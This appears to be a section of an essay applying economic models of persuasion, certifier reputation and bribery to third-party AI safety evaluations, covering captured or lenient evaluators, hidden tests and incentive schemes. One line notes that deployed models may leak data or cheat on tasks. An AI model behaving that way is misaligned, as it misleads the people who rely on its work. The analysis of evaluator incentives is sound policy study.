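Lipnowski and colleagues turn this cap into a general formula. They separate the messages that the sponsor would send when tampering from those that appear only when the institution works as designed. Messages that a tampering sponsor would send have the value they would have as cheap talk. The rest have the value they would have under binding commitment, but the formula reduces any payoff above the cap to the cap. If k is the share of messages that appear only in untampered reports, the sponsor's best payoff is the largest possible value of:

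(1 − k) × cheap-talk value + k × capped commitment value

Two conditions restrict the choice. The reader's beliefs after each message must average out to his initial belief, and the messages used for tampering must be common enough in every state of the world to include all the tampered reports. With x at 0.7 in the central bank example, k is 0.4. The favourable report is worth 2 and the other messages are worth 0.5 on average, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4.

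The paper derives two general results from this. One is that a weaker institution can help the reader, which the authors call productive mistrust. It arises when a highly credible sponsor would hide some of its bad news behind a middling message, as the leader does when an unfavourable report still gets her a small investment. A less credible sponsor has to reveal more of its bad news for readers to believe its good news. For almost all such sponsors, a drop in credibility leaves the reader strictly better off at some starting beliefs and levels of credibility.

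Productive mistrust can't happen in the prosecutor's case, because the judge has only two choices and already knows the defendant is innocent when she acquits. If the prosecutor could tamper with some reports, he could still get a 60% conviction rate as long as x was at least 4/7, but he would get no convictions below that. The judge would be right 70% of the time in either case.

The other result is that a small loss of credibility can suddenly and sharply reduce what the sponsor can achieve, as it does at 2/3 in the central bank example. Such a drop happens at some starting belief and some level of credibility unless the sponsor would get its favourite outcome whatever truth the reader learned. It rarely happens right at full credibility, because a reader can usually be persuaded without being certain. But if the firm made large investments only when it was sure that the economy was good,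 even a one in a thousand chance of tampering would stop it from making them. Safety claims that demand near-certainty are similarly vulnerable to a small chance of tampering.

Productive mistrust is a weak argument for tolerating compromised institutions, because it depends on the sponsor designing the study. If a law required the central bank always to run the study that reveals the truth, the firm's expected profit would be 1/2 at full credibility and 1/3 at x = 2/3, and would then fall slowly to about 0.31 at x = 1/2. Credibility would always help the firm, and its profit would not drop suddenly at any point. In the original example, the firm loses its information below x = 2/3 because the leader no longer has a reason to pay for a study, even though a study would still be useful to the firm.

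### Putting a developer in the leader's place

The following example applies Lipnowski and colleagues' model to AI, which they do not discuss. Suppose a developer wants a hospital to use its AI model. The hospital can use the AI model everywhere, run a small trial or reject it, with the same payoffs as the firm, and believes it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With probability x, the evaluator reports the actual results of the commissioned test, and otherwise it reports whatever the developer wants. If evaluators were known to be incorruptible, the developer would ask for a lenient test that a quarter of unsafe models would pass, and the hospital would gain nothing from the report. If a quarter to a third of evaluators were compromised, the developer would have to commission a much stricter test, and the hospital would be better off.

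Unlike the central bank, which could learn the truth about the economy, AI evaluators can't be sure that a model is safe. Suppose the best available test is the one from the earlier calculations, which passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 or more only if c is below about 23%, so the collapse would come at a credibility of 77% instead of 67%. With weaker tests, it would come at an even higher credibility.

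How well the model fits depends partly on who designs the test. Evaluators such as METR and Transluce bring their own methods, and developers mainly influence the conditions, such as which version of the AI system the evaluators get and for how many days. This still gives a developer a good deal of control over how much an evaluation can find. In the model, the reader also knows the design, but readers of system cards often do not. When the leader's credibility is 2/3, she commissions a strict study only because the firm can see that it is strict. If she could secretly swap it for a lenient one, she would, and the firm would learn to expect this. Similarly, a developer whose readers cannot see the design gets little credit for a demanding test, so it has little reason to ask for one.

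A sponsor that openly commits to a particular study may still want it to be imprecise. *Persuasion without ex-post commitment* (Kreutzkamp and Lou, 2025) considers a sponsor who can commit to what the study measures but not to reporting the result truthfully. Better information lets the sponsor make more precise claims, but it also makes readers less willing to believe them. The paper identifies when the sponsor is strictly better off with an imperfect study. An imprecise evaluation might therefore be deliberate, although limited time and immature methods explain imprecision at least as well.

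The model also assumes that the reader knows x, which readers of AI evaluations do not. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, show how a reader could use past records instead, although their reader does know how often a binding policy governs the sponsor's messages. The reader does not know what that policy is or what the sponsor says when free to choose. Before relying on the sponsor, the reader sees a sample of past recommendations, each matched with what turned out to be true. A trusted third party certifies the sample, and the sponsor cannot influence it. The reader only needs to learn how often each recommendation goes with each truth, not which recommendations were binding. A rule shuts down the channel if the record does not justify following its recommendations. With enough records, and under some conditions on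 how different the possible sponsors are, the reader can very probably rely on the messages safely.

AI evaluators have nothing like this record, since it may take years to learn whether a report on a rare danger was right. Developers would also have an interest in influencing which cases a report included. Zhang and Li say that their results would not apply if a sponsor could manipulate the sample, and that a model of reputation would be needed instead.

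Without such a record, whether persuasion works depends on readers' beliefs about x. If hospitals think that 40% of evaluators are compromised when only 5% are, the developer in the example gains nothing by commissioning an informative report instead of an empty one. Honest evaluators would then lose work because readers suspect other evaluators of being compromised.

It is also doubtful that developers care only about what readers do. A developer wants sales, but an accident caused by an unsafe model could cost it far more than one sale is worth, and its staff may not want to release something dangerous. As in Sobel and Crawford's model, the more a developer's interests overlap with the reader's, the more informative its statements should be. Lipnowski and colleagues note that Min (2021) allowed for sponsors whose interests depend on the truth. He found that more credibility never hurts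 the sponsor, and that in Sobel and Crawford's standard example, some credibility is strictly better than none for both the sponsor and the reader. However, a developer racing rivals may treat a delayed release as a certain loss and an accident as an unlikely one, and then the assumption that it only wants a favourable decision is roughly right.

Another assumption of the basic model, that tampering is equally likely whether the news is good or bad, is easier to relax. A developer with an unsafe model has more reason to pressure its evaluator, and Lipnowski and colleagues show that their results still hold if credibility depends on the truth. In the hospital example with perfect tests, only tampering with reports on unsafe models matters, because safe models would pass anyway. If 60% of unsafe models went to compromised evaluators, as in the earlier example of sorting, a pass would have a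 ratio of at most 1.7, and the hospital would not use the model everywhere even if all evaluators of safe models were honest.

### Extra tests that nobody sees

Two recent papers add evaluator shopping to the persuasion framework, modeling it as extra tests whose results the sponsor can publish or hide. Both assume that sponsors cannot fabricate results, so all the evaluators are honest in the sense used here.

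*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sponsor that commits to one public test and must show its result. The sponsor can then run further tests in private and disclose whichever results it wants. The drug industry motivates the model, because companies must report the trials they pre-register but have sometimes concealed or delayed the results of later ones. Merck, for instance, delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

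Being able to hide tests does not harm the sponsor if the reader knows how many it could have run. A sponsor known to be capable of three extra tests can run three uninformative ones and publish them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. When the reader is unsure of the number, as with a drug company or a developer with confidential contracts, the sponsor cannot prove that it didn't run another test.

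Whether the sponsor then suffers depends on what the reader would believe after its ideal public test. Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if the sponsor could gain by revealing more. For example, after an unfavourable central bank report, the firm is 25% sure that the economy is good and makes a small investment. The leader would gain from privately running a study that reveals the truth and publishing it only if the economy turned out to be good, so the firm would become suspicious whenever she published nothing further. In settings where higher beliefs lead to better actions for the sponsor, Dai and colleagues show that if the ideal test produces any non-credible belief, there are types of uncertainty about the number of hidden tests under which the sponsor always gets less than it would under full commitment. If the reader is nearly certain of the number, the sponsor can come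 close to its full-commitment payoff. The prosecutor doesn't have this problem, because a judge who acquits is already sure the defendant is innocent, and a judge who convicts is already doing what the prosecutor wants.

Suspicion can benefit the reader here too. If there is no upper limit on how many tests the sponsor might have run, the model has an equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour) in which the reader assumes the worst about anything left unproved and the sponsor reveals the whole truth in its first, public test. The model also has equilibria in which the sponsor reveals much less, and it does not determine which equilibrium will occur.

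*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) drops the public test. The sponsor runs all of its tests in private and shows the reader whatever it wants. It can still do as well as under full commitment, provided that it can always run at least one test and that the reader can respond to unexpected disclosures in a way the sponsor would dislike.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the reader will adopt it only if at least 75% sure that it is good. The sponsor can run exactly one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on. It repeats the same test as often as it can and publishes one pass if it gets any. The test passes every good product and a fifth of bad ones. If the sponsor had run the test only once, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 5 and make the reader 83% sure that the product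 is good. But with repeated testing, a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so the ratio is 3 and the reader is 75% sure, just enough to adopt the product. Under full commitment, the sponsor would have used a test that a third of bad products pass. Here it has to use a stricter test because the reader allows for unpublished attempts.

Unlike readers of AI evaluations, the reader in this model knows how the number of attempts varies, and the sponsor tightens its test to compensate. But if there is any chance that the sponsor could not run a single test, it cannot reach its full-commitment payoff, because the reader can't treat silence as proof that the product is bad. Similarly, a small AI developer that publishes no outside evaluation might have hidden a bad one or might have found no evaluator willing to do the job. This ambiguity protects developers who did hide something.

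The two papers seem to disagree about whether the sponsor can do as well as under full commitment, largely because they make different assumptions about what readers may believe after an unexpected disclosure. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, a reader may respond with any belief, including disbelief in conclusive proof, while Dai and colleagues require readers to accept proof when they see it. Arieli and Stewart also consider a similar requirement. For sponsors who care only about the reader's action, the condition they then need is the same as Dai and colleagues' condition that all beliefs be credible. The stricter requirement seems more reasonable for published evaluations that others can check. Neither paper combines hidden tests with compromised evaluators, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that the combination is much worse than either problem alone.

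Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, asks which rules serve the reader best when the sponsor investigates in private and can misreport only within limits. He finds that the reader does best if the sponsor can prove conclusive good news and nothing weaker. A sponsor that wants to persuade the reader then has to find out the whole truth, and it reveals what it finds. A regulator might imitate this by giving no credit for partial assurances, but the regulator would need a test that could prove a model safe, and no such test exists for the dangers that matter most. Escudé also shows that if the sponsor can't prove anything that would improve its position, its best outcome can be to learn and disclose nothing.

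### Tampering that leaves the pass rate unchanged

Readers may be able to see how many reports of each kind a sponsor issues even if they can't see how it produces them. For example, universities publish grade distributions, and rating agencies publish how many bonds get each rating. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, assume that a sponsor can tamper freely as long as the overall mix of messages stays the same, because a change in the mix would reveal the tampering. They call a reporting policy credible if no such tampering would benefit the sponsor.

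Their first example is a used-car seller. Three cars in ten are good, and buyers will buy a car if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. If the seller could commit to a rule for passing cars, she would pass all the good ones and three in seven of the bad ones, so 60% of cars would pass. But she earns the same from selling any car, and an unsold good car is worth more to her than an unsold bad one. She would therefore fail and keep all the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones in their place, which leaves the pass rate at 60%. Buyers foresee this, so she can't credibly tell them anything useful.

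The result is the opposite for a school grading its students, even with the same numbers. Employers will hire any student who is at least 50% likely to be able, and the school gains more from placing an able student than a weak one. Swapping their grades would make the school worse off, so its preferred policy is credible. If a sponsor cares only about the reader's action, as Lipnowski and colleagues assume, it gains nothing from any swap, so every policy is credible.

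A developer is like the school if it would rather release its safe models than its unsafe ones, for instance because it fears liability. It is like the car seller if making a model safe makes it less useful, so that unsafe models are more profitable to release. Holding the pass rate fixed would do little good in the second case, since the developer could get unsafe models passed in place of safe ones without changing the number that pass.

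Published totals would still help against the kind of tampering in the central bank example, which adds favourable reports without removing any. If half of all models were safe and tests were perfect, honest evaluators would pass half of the models. A published pass rate of two thirds would then imply that a third of evaluators were compromised. For this to work, readers would need a good estimate of what share of models are safe, and evaluators would have to publish every failure as well as every pass. There are also too few evaluations to distinguish a moderately inflated pass rate from chance variation.

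*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) shows that long-run dealings between the same sponsor and reader partly restore the sponsor's power to commit, through the same condition that the mix of messages is fixed. They restore it fully if the sponsor cares only about the reader's action.

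## Models of reputation and honest certification

In the persuasion models, the chance that a sponsor can tamper with a report is simply given. Models of reputation try to explain it. An evaluator who shades one report risks the work that depends on people believing the next one, and economists have worked out when that risk is enough to keep a certifier honest. (A certifier is anyone paid to vouch for another party's quality, such as an auditor or a rating agency.)

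### When a certifier refuses a bribe

Suppose a certifier earns a profit π every year for as long as readers trust it, and a client offers it a bribe b for a false report. If readers always find out and never trust the certifier again, taking the bribe costs it all of its profits from next year on. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar next year is worth to the certifier today. The lost profits are then worth δπ + δ²π + ..., which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ), and the certifier refuses the bribe if

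δπ/(1 − δ) ≥ b

A certifier that earns $100,000 a year in profit and is offered a $500,000 bribe refuses it if its discount factor δ is 0.9, because accepting would forfeit future profits with a present value of $900,000. If δ is 0.8, those profits are worth only $400,000, so it accepts. The threshold is a δ of about 0.83.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the risk of going out of business. If an evaluator with a δ of 0.9 also has a one in five chance each year of closing or being pushed out of the market, its effective δ is 0.72, and its future is worth only $257,000. Few AI evaluators can be sure they will still be in business in ten years.

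If readers discover a false report only with probability β, the left side of the condition shrinks to βδπ/(1 − δ). *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) has a one-period version, in which officials who assign people good or bad reputations lose their salary if caught taking bribes. An official will accept any bribe larger than β times the salary, and the paper assumes that β is typically close to zero. If readers discovered only one false report in fifty, the certifier that turned down $500,000 would accept anything above $18,000.

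A client can pressure a certifier without offering a bribe. If one of a certifier's n equally important clients threatens to leave unless it gets a favourable report, the certifier will lose 1/n of its future business by refusing. If it gives in, it will lose all of its future business with probability β, the chance of being discovered. It should refuse only if β is greater than 1/n. With five clients, the chance of discovery would have to be above 20%. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so each accounts for a large part of an evaluator's future business.

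### Why honesty may need high fees and few certifiers

In the basic condition, the bribe and the profit are fixed numbers, but *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) shows how both depend on the certifier's fee. A new producer arrives in each period with one product, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers would pay a price equal to the quality if they knew it, but only the producer does, so without certification every product sells for the average, 1/2.

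In a simple model, product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a certifier can measure it exactly and announce it for a fee p. Buyers pay the average quality of uncertified products for anything without a certificate. A producer whose quality is 2p is indifferent, because he gets 2p − p = p with a certificate and also p without one, which is the average quality of uncertified products when they range from 0 to 2p. Producers with higher quality, a share 1 − 2p of the total, buy certificates, and the rest don't. If inspections cost nothing, the certifier's profit is p(1 − 2p), which is highest at a fee of 0.25, when half of the producers buy and the profit is 0.125 per period.

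The certifier can also offer, before inspecting a product, to certify it as perfect in return for a bribe. A producer who would otherwise sell without a certificate, for p, will pay up to 1 − p. Buyers discover the true quality after the sale, and a certifier that lied never gets another customer. It therefore stays honest if

δ/(1 − δ) × p(1 − 2p) ≥ 1 − p

The fee affects both sides of the no-bribe condition. At a fee of 0.25, the certifier needs a δ of at least 0.857, but at 0.293 it needs only 0.854. The lower fee brings the highest profit, and so gives the certifier the most to lose, but a slightly higher fee barely reduces that profit and lowers the bribe. The bribe falls because some middling producers stop buying certificates, which raises the average quality of uncertified products, so the owner of a bad product gains less from a false certificate. A certifier with a δ of 0.855 is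 credible only if it charges between about 0.27 and 0.32, which is more than it would choose if nobody doubted it.

The difference is tiny in this example, and a high fee does not prove honesty. A more robust lesson is that a certifier earning almost nothing has almost nothing to lose. Strausz also allows for bribes that are worth less to the certifier than they cost the client, such as consulting contracts. If half the value is lost, the threshold at a fee of 0.25 falls from 0.857 to 0.75. Favours to AI evaluators would mostly take such indirect forms, including access and the prospect of a job, so they should be somewhat less tempting than cash that costs the client the same amount.

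Honesty is also easier to sustain when one certifier serves the whole market. A certifier that takes a bribe can do so only once before buyers catch it, and it then loses all its future business. If two certifiers split the market, each faces the same bribe but has half as much to lose. At a fee of 0.25, each would need a δ of at least 0.923 to stay honest. With a δ of 0.95, a single certifier could stay honest at a fee as low as 0.056, while two would have to charge at least 0.122. With a δ of 0.9, a single certifier could stay honest at a fee of 0.131, but two could not stay honest at any fee.

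Price competition therefore undermines a market of several honest certifiers. They undercut each other until the fee falls to the lowest level at which a certifier serving the whole market would stay honest. At that fee, a certifier serving only part of the market would not stay honest. Buyers in Strausz's model understand this and distrust any certifier that charges less, so the market ends up with a single certifier.

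The same pooling explains why producers use outside certifiers instead of vouching for themselves. If ten producers take turns to sell, a producer's concern for his own reputation keeps him honest only if δ is at least 0.96, whereas one certifier working for all ten needs only 0.854. With one or two producers, self-certification would work better. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms in a single online market* (2026) models sellers who can grade their own items. It finds that buyers can rely on a good reputation when items are cheap, but above a certain value, the gain from deceiving a buyer exceeds the reputation at risk, and only a third party's certificate is fully credible. However, the model assumes that a bad item can never get such a certificate, so it takes the certifier's honesty for granted.

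Strausz warns about the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that separated auditing from consulting. The law stopped clients from rewarding lenient auditors with consulting work, but it also removed profits that auditors would have lost if they were dishonest. A rule barring AI evaluators from doing other work for developers would have the same two effects. Where false reports are rarely discovered, the rule looks better than Strausz suggests, because without it a developer could reward a lenient evaluator every year, and the evaluator would rarely lose that income for dishonesty.

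### Competition when certifiers keep their word

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, reaches a nearly opposite view of competition, showing that it can lead certifiers to reveal everything. In the markets he considers, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and still captures much of the gain from trade. In Strausz's market, for example, a monopolist could give the same certificate to every producer who paid. If buyers assumed the worst about products without one, every producer would pay up to 1/2, and the certifier would earn four times as much as it does by measuring quality honestly. A competitor could attract the best producers by offering to show how good their products are.

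Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) point out in *The Credit Ratings Game* that Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a disclosure rule, whereas rating agencies do not. Because Lizzeri's certifiers always keep their promises, competition can only affect how much they promise. Strausz's certifiers keep a promise only if doing so is profitable, and competition reduces that profit. Which model suits AI evaluation better depends on whether outsiders can check that an evaluator did what it said. An evaluator that publishes its methods and lets others repeat its tests is closer to Lizzeri's certifiers. One whose work is kept confidential by contract is closer to Strausz's, and adding more such evaluators could make each of them less trustworthy.

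### Coarse verdicts and smaller bribes

The most a product's owner will pay for a false verdict is the amount by which it raises the product's price above what an honest verdict would bring. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, use this limit to explain why certifiers with precise information often publish only a few broad grades. In one of their examples, a product can be worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and the two higher values are equally likely. If the certifier publishes exact grades, the owner of a worthless product will pay up to 1 for the top grade. If it publishes only a pass or a fail, products worth 0.5 and 1 both pass, so a passing product is worth 0.75 on average and the owner of a worthless one will pay at most 0.75 for a pass.

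The certifier's regular profit is the same under both systems, so it can resist bribes at a lower δ with pass and fail. The paper's general formula puts the thresholds for this example at about 0.88 for exact grades and 0.84 for pass and fail. Its appendix prints 16/19 and 16/20, which do not fit the example's fee and demand. When there are only two levels of quality, a certifier can get a similar effect by deliberately giving some good products the same certificate as bad ones. This makes the lower certificate worth something, so sellers who would receive it will pay less for the higher one. Lizzeri's monopolist is safe from bribery for the same reason, since nobody pays extra for a certificate that everyone gets.

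Pollrich and Wagner warn that laws requiring rating agencies to give more precise ratings could make it harder for the agencies to stay honest. Scoring AI models out of 100, instead of pass or fail, would make a top score worth more than a pass, and so worth a larger bribe. Describing the tests in more detail would not have this effect.

### When clients want a lenient certifier

Strausz's certifier wants everybody to believe that it is accurate, but *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) shows why a certifier might prefer a reputation for only moderate accuracy. In the model, good products always pass, and the certifier catches bad ones with a probability that depends on its effort and on its skill, which nobody knows for certain. Clients pay a fixed fee in advance, so the certifier gains nothing directly from passing any particular product.

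In an example of the model, 40 of 100 sellers have good products, which buyers value at 1, and the other 60 have worthless ones. Certification costs 0.2. Each good product is also worth something to its owner, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the owner sells only if the price minus the cost of certification is higher than that value.

| Share of bad products the certifier catches | Good sellers who apply | Bad sellers who apply | Total clients |
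|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 71% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 79% | 30 | 7 | 37 |

Greater accuracy makes a certificate more valuable, which at first attracts both good sellers and bad sellers who hope to pass. As accuracy rises further, bad sellers give up, and the certifier loses more of them than it gains good ones. A certifier that catches 79% of bad products has a quarter fewer clients than one that catches 71%. Bouvard and Levy conclude that a certifier with a poor reputation for accuracy will work harder to improve it, while one that seems too accurate will weaken its tests, even at some cost to itself, to persuade bad clients that they might pass. They quote Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president of the rating agency Moody's, who said the company had a deliberate strategy to replace a culture of getting ratings right with one that was supposed to be "business-friendly".

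Competition can reduce this problem or make it worse. If each seller uses only one certifier, good sellers choose the most accurate one and bad sellers have to follow, which gives certifiers more reason to be accurate. If sellers use several certifiers, each report adds to the others, bad sellers find the combination too risky, and every certifier wants to seem more lenient than it would if it worked alone. Readers may still be better off, because the extra report is informative. In November, OpenAI engaged four evaluators at once, but they specialise in different areas, which probably weakens the effect.

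All of this depends on bad clients being able to stay away. Most AI evaluation is voluntary, so an evaluator known for finding serious problems may receive fewer invitations from the developers with the most to hide. If the law required every developer to be evaluated, and someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, evaluators would not need to attract reluctant clients.

### Building trust and then spending it

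A certifier that profits from a reputation for accuracy may still exploit that reputation by inflating its ratings. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that concern for reputation is enough to discipline agencies that rate complex financial products only if those agencies earn a sufficiently large share of their income from other work. If complex products become a major source of income, there is always some probability that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. In a reputation cycle, as Bolton and colleagues call it, an agency reports accurately until investors trust it and then inflates its ratings.

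A certifier's temptation to issue a false report grows as people trust it more, because a false report is worth more when people believe it. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because a certifier that has not yet exploited its reputation has the same record as one that never will.

Other income gives a certifier more reason to be honest, because lying puts that income at risk without increasing it. In the first example, a certifier with a δ of 0.8 took a bribe of $500,000. If it also earned $50,000 a year from unrelated work that a scandal would destroy, it would have $600,000 to lose and would refuse. By this reasoning, a consulting firm such as Accenture has more reason to protect its reputation than a small non-profit that only evaluates AI, provided that a scandal over AI would also drive away the firm's other clients.

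Bolton and colleagues also model issuers who can choose which ratings to publish and investors who take ratings at face value. Issuers pay the agency only for ratings they publish, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. If a highly rated investment later defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied. The agency therefore inflates a rating when its fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. For an investment that the agency privately thinks is bad, this expected loss is the value of its reputation, multiplied by the probability that the agency's assessment is right and by the probability that a bad investment defaults.

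Suppose the fee is 1, the agency's reputation is worth 10, and its judgement is right 90% of the time. If 20% of bad investments default, lying has an expected cost of 1.8, which is more than the fee, so the agency is honest. If 10% default, the expected cost is only 0.9, so the agency inflates the rating. If 1% default, the agency is honest only if its reputation is worth more than 111 times the fee. An AI evaluator testing for dangers that rarely materialise is in the same position as the agency in the 1% case.

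Trusting investors make ratings inflation more profitable because they overpay for investments with inflated ratings, which lets issuers pay agencies more. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect inflation to be worst in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from an inflated rating and don't buy at the inflated price, while trusting ones buy too much, and the market does worse than it would with no agency. Inflation therefore continues even when some investors understand the conflict of interest, because the trusting ones are enough to pay for it. Similarly, a few careful readers of a system card won't keep an evaluator honest if most customers only notice that somebody independent approved the model.

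Adding a second agency lets issuers shop for the better rating. In the basic model, two agencies are less efficient than one for a broad range of parameter values. In a two-period version, which derives the value of reputation instead of assuming it, two agencies are less efficient for all parameter values. Bolton and colleagues also consider the agreement that New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached with the three main agencies, under which issuers pay in advance whatever the result. In their model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings but does not stop shopping. Stopping it would also require publishing every rating that an issuer commissions. Advance payment may also give agencies less reason to invest in accuracy.

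*Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley) disputes the common view that ratings lost their value because issuers began to pay for them. In its model, concern for reputation keeps ratings sound, and the remaining distortion is that buyers of ratings need not reveal them. The paper draws attention instead to regulators' reliance on ratings. Under the no-bribe condition, this reliance could matter because a dishonest certifier suffers only if clients stop buying its reports once readers stop believing them. If a rule requires a company to have a report but accepts one from any certifier, clients will keep buying, and the certifier loses little by lying. An accord that calls for an "independent external auditor" without saying who qualifies could have this effect.

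### Strict and lenient certifiers side by side

Strict and lenient certifiers can both stay in business if they serve different clients. Suppose readers know which evaluators are strict and which pass everyone, and being thought safe is worth 100 to a developer. As before, a strict evaluator passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If only developers of safe models hire strict evaluators, a pass from a strict evaluator is worth 100 and a pass from a lenient one is worth nothing. Hiring a strict evaluator is then worth 90 on average to a developer with a safe model and 10 to one with an unsafe model.

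If a strict evaluation costs between 10 and 90 more than a lenient one, developers of safe models will pay for it and developers of unsafe models will not, so readers can tell which models are safe from the developer's choice of evaluator. If the difference is less than 10, developers of unsafe models will also hire strict evaluators in the hope of passing, and readers will have to rely on the results to tell the models apart. If it is more than 90, nobody will hire a strict evaluator.

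If readers can't tell the evaluators apart, a pass is worth the same whoever issues it, so even a developer with a safe model prefers a lenient evaluator, because a strict one would fail it one time in ten. Developers of safe and unsafe models then all choose lenient evaluators, unless strict ones charge less. Strict evaluators can charge more only if readers know they are strict. This may be possible in practice, since better pollution auditors in Gujarat seem to earn somewhat more. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) finds a similar division when certifiers compete on both fees and standards. One certifier sets a high standard and the other sets the minimum, and buyers can infer something about a seller's quality from which one it chooses.

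Lenient evaluators can survive even though informed readers ignore their reports, because some readers trust any report and any report satisfies some rules. Separation is also less complete in practice, because developers often don't know whether their own models are safe. Hiring a strict evaluator therefore shows only that a developer is confident in its model, which is weaker evidence than the example implies.

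Making readers pay for evaluations would remove the developer's hold over the evaluator's income, but it would also remove the signal of quality that a developer gives by buying one. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare certification bought by sellers with certification bought by buyers. When sellers pay, buyers can infer something about quality from the purchase itself. When buyers pay, they use certification to inspect quality and want it most when they are most unsure, so a profit-maximising certifier sets a price that keeps them unsure. The comparison does not settle who should pay, because it concerns how informative the market becomes, not how easily clients can bribe certifiers.

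### What readers must be able to observe

Readers can punish a dishonest evaluator only if they know who wrote the report. When a system card mentions an outside evaluator without naming it, the evaluator's reputation is not at stake. Developers could easily fix this by naming the evaluator.

Readers also need the evaluator's past reports, including the unfavourable ones. If contracts keep those confidential, a strict evaluator's public record contains only passes and looks the same as a lenient one's. Someone could collect the records and grade evaluators, as Anthropic has proposed, but the grader would also need the right incentives. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, model a platform that publishes sellers' reputations and earns a commission on their sales, and find that it has an incentive to inflate those reputations. A grader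 of AI evaluators should not earn more when developers buy more evaluations.

When catastrophes are rare, the hardest thing to observe is whether past reports were right. In Strausz's model, buyers learn this soon after every sale. But suppose a compromised AI evaluator has passed 20 unsafe models, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a visible disaster. There is a 37% chance that none of them will cause one within five years, and the evaluator's record will look clean until one does.

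A disaster would not settle whether the evaluator lied. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell after a default whether the rating agency lied, but admit that this is difficult in practice. An honest evaluator using Kaur's benchmark of 520 prompts would miss a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand about 59% of the time. If a fifth of evaluators are compromised and pass everything, a disaster involving such a model should raise a reader's suspicion of its evaluator only from 20% to about 30%. Strausz notes that when buyers cannot detect lies reliably, they may punish certifiers who did nothing wrong. Losing its reputation also cannot cost an evaluator more than its future income, however much harm its false report allowed.

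Less dramatic failures can provide some of the missing feedback, since a model that leaks data or cheats on tasks will do so often enough for people to notice. Regulators could also pay for backchecks, in which someone independent repeats some of an evaluator's tests without warning. For the certifier that earns $100,000 a year and has a δ of 0.9, a one in five chance that a backcheck would expose a false report would make it refuse any bribe below $180,000. The checkers would need access to the same version of the model, which only the developer can give. They would also miss any danger that the original tests were too weak to reveal.

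## Simulations of captured evaluators in AI markets

Most models of reputation follow one certifier and assume that everyone immediately works out the best response. Simulations model many evaluators and developers who adjust to one another, either by copying whoever does well or by having a language model choose their next move. Each simulation here includes a different kind of failure, from evaluators who save money on testing to evaluators who let the developer persuade them.

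### Paying evaluators for what they catch

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) simulates 50 AI developers and 50 private evaluators, called regulators in the paper. The government makes every developer work with an evaluator but cannot tell careful evaluators from cheap ones. A careful evaluator catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time and loses 1 unit of money. A cheap one catches nobody and breaks even. Developers race each other in pairs for a large prize. A developer that skips safety work moves faster and usually wins, but it may cause a disaster and lose the prize. A developer caught skipping safety work must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

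Developers see which kind of evaluator they have before they choose how to behave. They can always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when the evaluator is careful. Participants occasionally try a new strategy. Otherwise, they compare their earnings with a random peer's and tend to copy the peer if it earned more, without calculating an optimal strategy. Bova and colleagues calculate how much time the market spends in each state in the long run.

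Evaluators matter most in what the paper calls the dilemma zone, where society would prefer developers to be safe but competition makes them unsafe. If skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78%. Below that, society gains from speed, and above it developers are careful without supervision. (The paper prints the two inequalities the wrong way round, but its payoffs and its own example fit only this reading.)

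A flat subsidy would not help, because cheap evaluators would collect it too. Bova and colleagues compare two conditional payments. A bounty pays an evaluator only for catching an unsafe developer. A "vigilant" payment goes to every evaluator, but the government takes it back if the evaluator missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, evaluators earn the following:

| Developers are | Careful evaluator, bounty | Cheap evaluator, bounty | Careful evaluator, vigilant | Cheap evaluator, vigilant |
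|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the evaluator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

At this size, the bounty does not cover the cost of careful testing even when every developer is unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 would cover it at first. But developers facing careful evaluators start to act safely, so the evaluators have nobody left to catch and go back to cheap testing. In the long run no evaluator invests in careful testing, and developers in the dilemma zone are as unsafe as if there were no bounty.

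The vigilant payment works because it rewards evaluators for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. When developers adapt to their evaluator, as in the last row, only careful evaluators keep the payment. The payment must be larger than the extra cost of careful testing divided by 1 − d², where d is the cheap evaluator's detection rate. That threshold is 1 here, and it would be 1.33 if cheap evaluators caught half of the unsafe developers.

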